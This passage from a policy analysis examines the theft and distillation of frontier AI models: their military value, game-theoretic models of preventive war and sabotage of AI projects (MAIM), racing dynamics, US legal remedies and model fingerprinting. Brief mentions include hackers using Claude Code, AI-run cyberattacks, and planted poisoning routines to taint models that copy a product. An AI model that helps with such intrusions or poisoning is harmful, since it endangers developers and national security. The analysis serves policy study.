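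Cyber operations avoid nearly all of these difficulties because the weapon is software. The group that used Claude Code in 2025 relied mostly on free hacking tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to the model. A stolen model could therefore add to a state's hacking power within weeks, but would probably take years to improve its aircraft or missiles.

Tacit knowledge may also become easier to steal. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Lohn observes that companies are now writing down much of this knowledge so that AI agents can use it. If a weapons maker did this thoroughly, an intruder could steal the experience behind its blueprints along with the blueprints. That would weaken Gilli and Gilli's argument about weapons in general, though it would not give the thief the factories.

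### Smuggled chips and military users

Extra compute and stolen models add to military power in different ways. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes a rough measure of AI-based national power that combines a country's total compute with the number of recent-generation frontier models it has. A stolen model raises the model count by one without adding compute. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would add about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak, but no models.

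Many military tasks would use only a small share of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose an intelligence service wanted a model to read a billion intercepted messages a day, each 500 tokens long, or about 5.8 million tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate in the earlier calculation, the service would need 5,800 chips, less than 1 percent of the estimate. If it used older chips that ran at a fourteenth of that rate, it would need about 81,000, or 12 percent.

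It is hard to establish who uses the smuggled chips. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations concern front companies, brokers and missing stock, and evidence that a chip reached China does not prove that the military has it. A private buyer may also be working for the state. Lee describes a hacking group whose websites the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing, and US officials say the company's clients included the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. The case did not involve smuggled chips, but it shows how a company can conceal a military customer.

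Tracing smuggled chips would not be enough to determine their military effect. A civilian company that meets its needs with smuggled chips leaves more Chinese-made ones for the army. But an army that needs only a few thousand chips could probably get them from domestic suppliers even if all smuggling stopped. In that case, smuggling matters less for any one military operation than for the quality of the models that Chinese developers can train and the army can later use.

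The location of chips also matters more in a war. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About a million of these were in rented data centres abroad, where a foreign government could cut off access. Losing them would raise the share of smuggled chips from 16 percent to 25 percent.

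## Predicting how rivals respond to a sudden shift in power

A state that expects a rival to gain power from a stolen model can act before that happens. It can negotiate, speed up its own AI programme, sabotage the rival's, or go to war. Its choice depends largely on how large and fast it expects the shift to be, and on whether the rival can credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

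### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is private information, since each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and may gain by exaggerating or hiding them.

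The other main reason states go to war is the commitment problem. No court can enforce agreements between states, so a state that will be stronger next year cannot credibly promise to keep this year's terms. A declining rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

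German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia's interests in the Balkans clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria, and Russia might have avoided war by promising restraint there. But the promise was not worth making, because a stronger Russia could have broken it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

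### The attack condition

Suppose a declining state, A, and a rising state, B, divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A would win a war now with probability p, and the winner would keep the prize for good. From the next period on, A's chance of winning would be p − Δ. War would reduce A's payoff by d_A and B's by d_B, measured as shares of the prize. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times the same payoff today, so the stream of prizes is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ).

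If A fights now, it can expect

(p − d_A) ÷ (1 − δ)

If A waits, B can offer it the entire prize for one period. After that, B could expect 1 − p + Δ − d_B per period from a war, and will not accept less. That leaves A with at most p − Δ + d_B per period, so peace is worth no more than

1 + δ(p − Δ + d_B) ÷ (1 − δ)

A attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the attack condition:

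δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + d_A + δd_B

With p = 0.7, d_A = d_B = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.03 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.22. Dividing by 0.9 gives a threshold of about 0.24. A sudden fall of 0.3 in A's chance of winning exceeds this threshold, so it leads to war.

| A's chance of winning | Value to A of fighting now | Most that A can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.7 | 6 | 8 |
| Falls to 0.4 next period | 6 | 5.5 |
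| Falls to 0.4 in three steps of 0.1 | 6 | 6.4 |

When the same fall comes in three steps, B can let A have the whole prize for three periods instead of one. B accepts this because its share will be much larger later, and A does better than it would by fighting. If both states care almost as much about the future as the present, the threshold for a sudden fall approaches 0.2, their combined cost of war.

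### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation assumes that both states know each other's strength and costs and foresee the shift. It treats each government as a single decision-maker that cares only about average results. It also assumes that war settles the dispute permanently, that no ally intervenes, and that A can stop the shift only by fighting.

It also gives A everything that peace saves, which is the most favourable bargain A could hope for. If the attack condition holds, no bargain can prevent war. If it does not hold, peace is possible but not certain. Fearon has the rising state make all the demands and push its rival to the edge of fighting. In the notation used here, his condition becomes

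δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + d_A)

The threshold then drops from 0.24 to about 0.04, so even three steps of 0.1 lead to war. To avoid war, B would have to spread the fall over at least seven equal steps. Slower shifts are safer in both versions, but how slow they must be depends heavily on who has the better bargaining position.

The cost of war matters just as much. If war would cost A more than 0.51 of the prize, as a nuclear war easily could, A would not attack even if it expected its chance of winning to fall to zero. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

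Fearon argues that AGI could cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse it. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its opponent's territory instead. He therefore sees little reason to panic if a rival reaches AGI first.

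The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's 1995 theory to reach a more worrying conclusion, that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The disagreement is mainly about the size of Δ. Fearon's case is convincing for the survival of nuclear states, but he accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might matter.

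Leaders also act on their beliefs when those beliefs are wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Three thefts with different effects

**The follower steals and the leader foresees it.** In this case the leader is the declining state, and the attack condition holds if it expects the theft to cut its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. Copying the weights comes closer to causing such a sudden fall than distillation, which works more gradually.

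The follower would find it hard to calm the leader. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. A follower that stole a model can't convincingly give back the file, but it could give up some of the chips it needs to run the model, which are easier to count than copies of a file. Licences that slow a shift would also help by turning one large step into several small ones.

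A leading state that sees a theft coming would probably try to block it first, since moving the weights to a better-protected system costs far less than a war. It has a serious motive for a preventive attack when it learns of the theft too late to stop the copying but before the thief can use the model. This period could last for months because integrating the model into a military takes time.

**The follower steals in secret, and the shift is over by the time the leader finds out.** The leader's chance of winning is already 0.4 and will not fall further, so Δ is now zero and the attack condition fails. The leader has missed the chance to fight from a stronger position. A thief therefore has a reason to keep the theft secret until the model is in use. But if the stolen model also speeds up the thief's research, power keeps shifting after the discovery, and the leader's preventive motive can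 return.

Secrecy creates a different danger. A leader that still believes its chance of winning is 0.7 might offer the follower only 0.2 of the prize, the amount the follower could have expected from war before the theft. The follower can now expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it refuses. It can't easily explain why, since revealing the theft would help the leader prepare.

Japan had a similar difficulty convincing Russia of its strength before their war in 1904. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Russia continued to refuse serious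 concessions, and Japan attacked.

**The follower steals to cancel a lead it feared.** Here the follower is the declining state, because the leader's next model threatens to cut the follower's chance of winning. Suppose that chance will soon fall by 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.4. The follower's chance might be high today because it has stronger conventional forces near the disputed territory. If theft prevents just 0.06 of the fall, the remaining 0.24 is just below the threshold, and the follower no longer has to attack.

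Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Better security could then raise the risk of war while reducing the risk of theft. Russia may be a poor example, since it has too little computing power to gain much from a frontier model. The argument fits China better, though China has less to fear from being unable to steal models because it has its own developers.

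If a theft of this kind only prevents a shift in power, the leader loses an advantage it expected but keeps its present position. But a follower with more factories or better-prepared forces might use the same model more effectively and push the leader's chance of winning below its present level. The leader, rather than the follower, would then have the preventive motive.

### Acting on a suspicion

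A leader will seldom know for certain whether a rival has stolen a model. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies shifts in power that a state chooses to bring about, for example by starting a weapons programme. If its rivals can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state and peace lasts. If they can't, the state may hope to finish the programme before they detect it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the danger with Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 and where it found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

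Theft fits this account well because it is deliberate and hard to see. In the worked example, the leader can get at most 8 from peace if there was no theft, and at most 5.5 if a theft will cut its chance of winning by 0.3. Let q be the probability that the theft took place. The leader attacks if

6 > 8(1 − q) + 5.5q

The leader needs less proof before it attacks when it fears a worse theft. If it fears a fall of 0.3, it attacks when it is more than 80 percent sure of a theft. If it fears a fall of 0.5, peace after a theft is worth at most 3.7, and a probability of 47 percent is enough for it to attack.

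False alarms are therefore most dangerous when they concern the most capable models. Evidence after an intrusion can be incomplete. Lee notes that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the AI-run attack of July 2026 without naming the attacker. A government that received a similarly incomplete report of a model theft would have to judge whether the weights had been stolen and whether the thief could use them.

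The follower can't easily prove its innocence. It could open its data centres to inspectors, but they might learn its secrets, and they would miss a model stored elsewhere. If the leader's intelligence services can show that a theft failed, they reduce both uncertainty and the risk of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

War is a very costly way to stop an AI project. In the example, sabotage that prevented the whole fall would leave the declining state with 8, against 6 from war. If a failed attempt had no other cost, sabotage would be better than war even with a success rate of just over one in five:

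5.5 + 2.5 × chance of success > 6

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The threat of this response should deter each state from making the attempt.

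Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against them as a direct way to reduce an opponent's AI capacity.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets because their data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to build underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of leading chips for months or years. They suggest states should treat fully automated AI research as the main warning sign. To keep the arrangement stable, states would agree in advance how to escalate and would let others verify what their projects were doing.

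Critics doubt several parts of this deterrence proposal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether retaliation would be reliable, whether victims could identify the saboteur, and whether one state could gain a decisive advantage at all. They also answer David Abecassis, who warns that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react.

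Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or identifying anyone, because the sabotage itself stops the project. That answers the point about attribution but makes accurate observation more important, since a state has to know what to attack and when. Hendrycks is defending his own proposal in a publication that he edits and his Center for AI Safety funds. The same publication carried the article on observability.

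Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage would divert money from the race, and that repeated warnings would show how seriously other states took the matter. On that account, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can slow a determined state and push it towards less provocative methods, but may not deter it.

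Stronger protection against theft also weakens MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving rival states able to watch and sabotage. That means roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and a laboratory that reached SL5 would weaken MAIM. Both authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. They expect threats of sabotage to slow AI development but also to carry a high risk of war.

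An intruder with enough access to damage a model may also be able to copy it. Theft leaves both states with the model, so a follower with plenty of chips might prefer to steal it. A follower without them might prefer sabotage, which leaves neither state with the model. The leader may be unable to tell whether an intruder intended theft or sabotage.

Sabotage can also reward whoever acts first. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. In the worked example those costs total 0.2, so a state would be under pressure to attack if its chance of winning were 0.7 when striking first and 0.45 when striking second, an advantage of 0.25. Covert sabotage costs much less than war, so a far smaller advantage could produce the same pressure.

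Other proposals are meant to reduce what an attack could achieve. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption, much as Cold War states protected their ability to strike back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance alongside resilience. In the attack condition, resilience reduces the fall that a state has to fear. It would help most if both sides had it, because a leader that protected only itself might seem to be preparing to dominate.

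### Racing without fighting

A state or company can also respond to a threatened shift by hurrying its own AI development. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

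A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The table gives the results for two teams that care only about winning safely themselves (e = 1). Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Chance of disaster |
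|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

In this model, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing improves its odds only slightly by cutting safety a little, but a leader that knows exactly how close its rival is cuts safety just enough that the rival can't overtake it. With a known lead of 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If a theft reduces that lead to 0.1 and both teams know it, the chance rises to 90 percent.

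A theft that brings in another serious competitor has a similar effect. When there are three teams and none knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of two-thirds, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent.

More information can reduce the risk of disaster. If hostility between two teams (e) is 0.5 and their capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability, but 42 percent when each knows both. A less hostile follower is more willing to let a clearly superior leader win safely.

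This complicates the case for openness between rivals. In a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads to disaster because fierce rivalry encourages companies and states to cut corners.

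Knowing that a rival has not stolen a model can prevent a mistaken attack, which is the danger Kreps addresses. The racing model deals with careless releases, which may become more likely when the rival is known to be two weeks behind. Openness about thefts and safeguards therefore looks more useful than a continually updated comparison of capabilities.

The racing model also simplifies heavily by assuming that each team chooses its level of safety once and that safety work never makes its AI more useful. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company with a narrow lead does not always choose speed, although one short delay is weak evidence of what it would do after a confirmed theft.

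### How firms respond

Companies have a weaker commitment problem than states because they can't go to war, and courts can enforce contracts between companies in the same country. A developer that fears a stolen copy of its model can sue, cut prices, release its next model sooner or become more secretive.

A lawsuit is the closest equivalent to a preventive attack, because it can keep a copy off the market. In the earlier pricing example, a copier with plenty of chips costs the owner $8.2 billion over the year. A 5 percent chance of a court order stopping the copier on the first day would be worth about $410 million. If the order came after nine months, the same chance would be worth about $100 million, because the owner would already have lost most of the sales. A court can do little to a foreign company with no business or property within its reach.

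An early price cut is expensive if the theft never happens. If the owner in the example cut its price from $12 to $4 to discourage a copier, and kept every customer, it would earn $3.6 billion instead of $10 billion. That $3.6 billion is less than half of what its research cost. Waiting to cut the price until the copier arrives is usually better, unless customers would then be hard to win back.

Releasing a better model sooner shortens the time a stolen copy competes with the owner's best product. If the copy appears after four months and the owner releases its next model in month 8 instead of month 12, the owner avoids about $2.7 billion of losses on the old model. But it also has four fewer months to test and protect the new one, which could make the next theft easier.

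A developer can instead keep its strongest model for its own staff. This would prevent distillation and leave rivals knowing less about how far ahead the developer was. That might make them less inclined to rush, as in the racing model, but foreign governments would also be unsure what the developer had built and whether they needed to steal or sabotage it.

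## Using property rights to deter theft

An early court order against someone who copies a model can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its developer, but US law has no single property right in a trained model. Owners have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, each of which covers only part of what a thief can take.

| Legal tool | What it protects | What the claimant must prove | Main remedy |
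|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law (Defend Trade Secrets Act) | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret | That the information was secret, and that the defendant got, used or disclosed it improperly | Court orders, and damages that a judge can triple for wilful theft |
| Economic Espionage Act | The same secrets | Knowing theft, beyond reasonable doubt; for espionage, also an intended or known benefit to a foreign state | Up to 15 years in prison, and fines |
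| Computer misuse law (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Computers and the data on them | Access without permission, or beyond it | Prison; damages if the victim lost at least $5,000 |
| Copyright | Original human expression, including software code | Ownership, and copying of the protected part | Court orders and damages |
| Contract | The promises a user made | A binding agreement, a breach and a loss | Usually damages |
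| Sanctions and trade blacklists | National security and foreign policy | Nothing in court; officials need grounds to act | Loss of access to US goods, banks or markets; no payment to the owner |

A legal right deters a calculating copier if

chance of losing in court × amount the court can collect > gain from copying

In the earlier pricing example, a copier with plenty of chips gained $1.8 billion and cost the owner $8.2 billion. A court that tripled the owner's loss would award $24.6 billion, so a chance of just over 7 percent of losing the case would deter a copier that could pay the full award. A copier with only $100 million within the court's reach would still profit even if it were certain to lose.

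### Trade secrets and the Ding verdict

Trade secret law is the best fit for weights and unpublished training methods. It protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company with careless security can lose its legal claim as well as its model. The law also permits reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival may work out a training method from published papers. A developer that publishes its weights loses trade secret protection for them.

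In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the theft counts, prosecutors had to prove that particular files were trade secrets and that Ding knowingly took them for someone else's benefit, aware that this would injure Google. For the espionage counts, they also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled.

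Ding supplied some of that proof himself. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Google could list the files and show when he uploaded them. He also lived in California, where the FBI could arrest him. If an anonymous hacker abroad copied a model's weights, prosecutors would probably have no written evidence of motive and no defendant.

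The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the jury did not have to decide whether model weights or a model's answers can be trade secrets. But the verdict shows that prosecutors can explain AI hardware designs to a jury and prove that they are valuable secrets. Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone in China had built anything from the files, so a thief can be convicted before the theft has shifted any power.

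Companies find it harder to win a lawsuit against a rival that hires their staff. In September 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its employees to obtain source code and data-centre methods. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had described possible misconduct by some former employees but had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used what they took.

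The know-how in researchers' heads has even less protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot stop people from taking a new job merely because of what they know, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. These rules allow some secrets to leak, but they also let skilled people move to wherever they are most useful.

### Testing the laws on distillation

Distillation fits these laws badly because the copier uses a service that the owner sells to the public. In April 2026 Lohn told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer misuse, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. 何 reports that a White House memorandum that month also treated existing computer misuse and trade secret law as inadequate against large-scale distillation.

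**Trade secrets.** A provider will struggle to show that an answer it gave to a customer was secret, but it has a better argument when a competitor collects answers in bulk. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them. Toner similarly suggests that distillation could count as improper acquisition if it lets a competitor recreate a developer's training data. Developers' claims are probably strongest over model reasoning that they hide from users.

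In an economic espionage case, prosecutors would face the same question about secrecy and would also have to prove a benefit to a foreign state. Evidence that a Chinese company distilled Claude to sell a cheaper model would not be enough.

Just Security considers computer misuse law a more direct fit than trade secret law, because the distillers used false credentials to get around access restrictions. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who pays under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers has therefore probably not broken this law. The case is much stronger against a company that returns under a false name after the provider has banned it.

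Copyright offers less help because US law protects only works with a human author, and an algorithm sets a model's weights. The engineers' choices might count as authorship, but that argument is untested. The human-author requirement also excludes most of a model's answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic give their customers any rights that do exist in them. US digital copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but a developer can't easily use that rule if the answers behind the lock have no copyright.

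**Contract.** Breach of contract is the clearest claim, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns broke their terms of service, according to Toner. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from resellers, may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The loss is also hard to prove when the distiller paid the normal price for every answer. And a company cannot always use its terms to create rights that copyright law withholds. In 2024 a federal judge rejected the social network X's contract claims over scraped public posts partly for that reason.

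Sanctions avoid these questions because the government doesn't have to show that anyone owned the answers. To put a company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first. The government would next bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training and freeze the assets of people who ran the campaigns. It would impose full sanctions on the companies only if the campaigns continued, and at each step it would state what the companies must do to end the pressure.

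A blacklist can punish a company without changing its behaviour. The US government listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic still detected distillation by the company in June and July 2026. Listed Chinese firms have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. Beijing could retaliate against listings by restricting exports of rare earth metals. Listing requires less proof than a trial, which makes it quicker but also makes mistakes more likely. The government has already made errors over dates in its September advisory on distillation.

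### The bill on model theft

The main US proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced it on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

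- It gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions.
- It uses false or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. They would have 180 days to assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks. The government would publish the attackers' names, and the president could freeze their US assets. The bill creates no new crime and gives developers no new right to sue. Despite the bill's title, its definition of an attack refers to querying, so it may not cover a hacker who copies the weights.

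Another weakness of the timetable is that officials would have to vote within 210 days on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only those they had identified for attacks after the initial assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the compulsory vote would cover about a month of attacks. It would not cover the campaigns that prompted the bill, though the president could still impose sanctions for them.

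In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants changes to protect legitimate research. Critics quoted by 何 object that the bill's definition depends on private terms of service, which vary between companies and change often. A French start-up that paid under its own name could end up on the public list if it trained a competing model against a provider's terms, but an American one could not, because the list covers only foreign entities. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company.

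The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026) by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga tried to attach a version of it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version put the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, in charge of the list of attackers. A list of amendments to the defence bill includes one from Huizenga on a different subject, which suggests that the attempt failed (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*).

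Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026), and nothing suggests that it had become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. Democrats have won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A reintroduced version has a reasonable chance of passing because the committee vote was unanimous.

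Two narrower proposals focus on defence. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the institute would first have to distinguish an attack from ordinary sharing between developers. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the second proposal, which would help developers share information about attacks. This could be more useful than another penalty, because one company may distil outputs from several American providers.

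### When the taker is abroad

US courts can punish a foreign company that has something to lose in the United States. The Chinese radio maker Hytera hired engineers from the American company Motorola in Malaysia, and they brought thousands of confidential documents with them. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld trade secret damages covering Hytera's sales around the world, because it had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The court had some leverage because Hytera also sold radios in the United States, but a developer that serves only Chinese customers would have much less reason to obey a US court.

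The United States usually cannot arrest suspects who stay in China. In 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, but it has never brought them to trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source from the American aviation industry. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for economic espionage and other crimes. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Charges can therefore restrict where suspects travel, but a government that values a captured suspect may be able to get him back.

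A trial can also expose the secret the owner wants to protect. The owner has to say exactly what the secret is, and the defendant's lawyers and experts must be able to examine it. A judge can seal the records, but someone may still leak them. A developer with one valuable training method may choose to lose a case, or never bring one, rather than explain the method to its competitor's lawyers. If the evidence comes from an intelligence service, the government may also refuse to reveal how it knows about the theft.

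The law deters theft least when a state tolerates or orders it. Foreign states are largely immune from private lawsuits in US courts, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to punish China's own intelligence service. Damages would also do little to deter a government that wants a model for military use. Sanctions that harm its economy may deter it more, but another government must be willing to impose them and accept retaliation.

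### Proving where a model came from

Technical evidence can help an owner show that a rival's model was derived from its own. One kind is a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern that a copied model is likely to keep, such as an odd answer to a secret question. Developers can plant fingerprints in their models. According to Lohn, the code that Anthropic accidentally released in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product.

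In 2024, students at Stanford University released a model called Llama3-V that closely resembled MiniCPM, a Chinese open model. The Chinese developers had trained MiniCPM to read characters on ancient bamboo strips, using data they had never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. This accidental fingerprint settled the dispute over copying, and the students withdrew their model and apologised.

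Suppose an owner plants 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 10 percent chance of giving the planted answer to each. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least eight matches is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 20 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,400. Eight matches would be strong evidence against a single suspect. An investigator who tested 100 unrelated models would still have a 4 percent chance of finding at least one false match.

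Fingerprints can show that two models are related, but they seldom show how the second developer got the material. The developer may have got it indirectly, as may be the case with Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude. Close similarities between the weights are better evidence of copying, but the owner needs access to the suspect's weights file to find them. Owners can't run either test on a stolen model that the thief uses only in-house.

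As in a trial, the owner needs to keep the questions secret, because a thief who learns them can train the model to answer them differently. The owner could lodge the questions and expected answers with a neutral body before releasing the model, to show that it did not invent the test afterwards. It should also keep some questions unused for later cases.

### The complaint from authors

American developers want to stop others from training on their models' outputs, but they trained those models on other people's writing and pictures, often without permission. After Anthropic published its distillation figures in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. Musk's AI company competes with Anthropic, but many authors and publishers make the same complaint.

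Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, attribute the conflict to poorly defined property rights. Online text became a valuable input for AI before courts decided who could use it. *The New York Times* accuses OpenAI of knowingly copying its articles for training, and says ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. OpenAI replies that "fair use", an exception in US copyright law, allows it to train on publicly available material, and that such reproduction is rare and unintended. Beraja and Yuchtman call it ironic that the outputs of these models are now a contested input too.

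The developers and their supporters argue that distillers did something worse. Just Security points to the distillers' tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also argues that authors can sue American companies in American courts, while a developer is unlikely to recover its losses from a Chinese company. The point about courts has some merit, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training on books was itself fair use.

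The difference in conduct between distillation and collecting training data is less clear. Just Security accepts that American developers may often have broken websites' terms of service when they collected training data. If breaking such terms is enough to make distillation theft, much of that collection would be theft too. A rule against using false identities and evading bans would be easier to apply to both distillers and American developers.

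In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, but US agencies condemned Chinese distillation, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A broad right to train on other people's work could help distillers defend themselves against copyright claims, though courts may be less lenient towards anyone who uses the material to build a direct substitute.

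Lohn argues that Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect American AI before it asks the public to accept harms such as copyright infringement for the technology's sake. Otherwise, authors would be harmed partly for China's benefit.

### Do stronger rights steady technological change?

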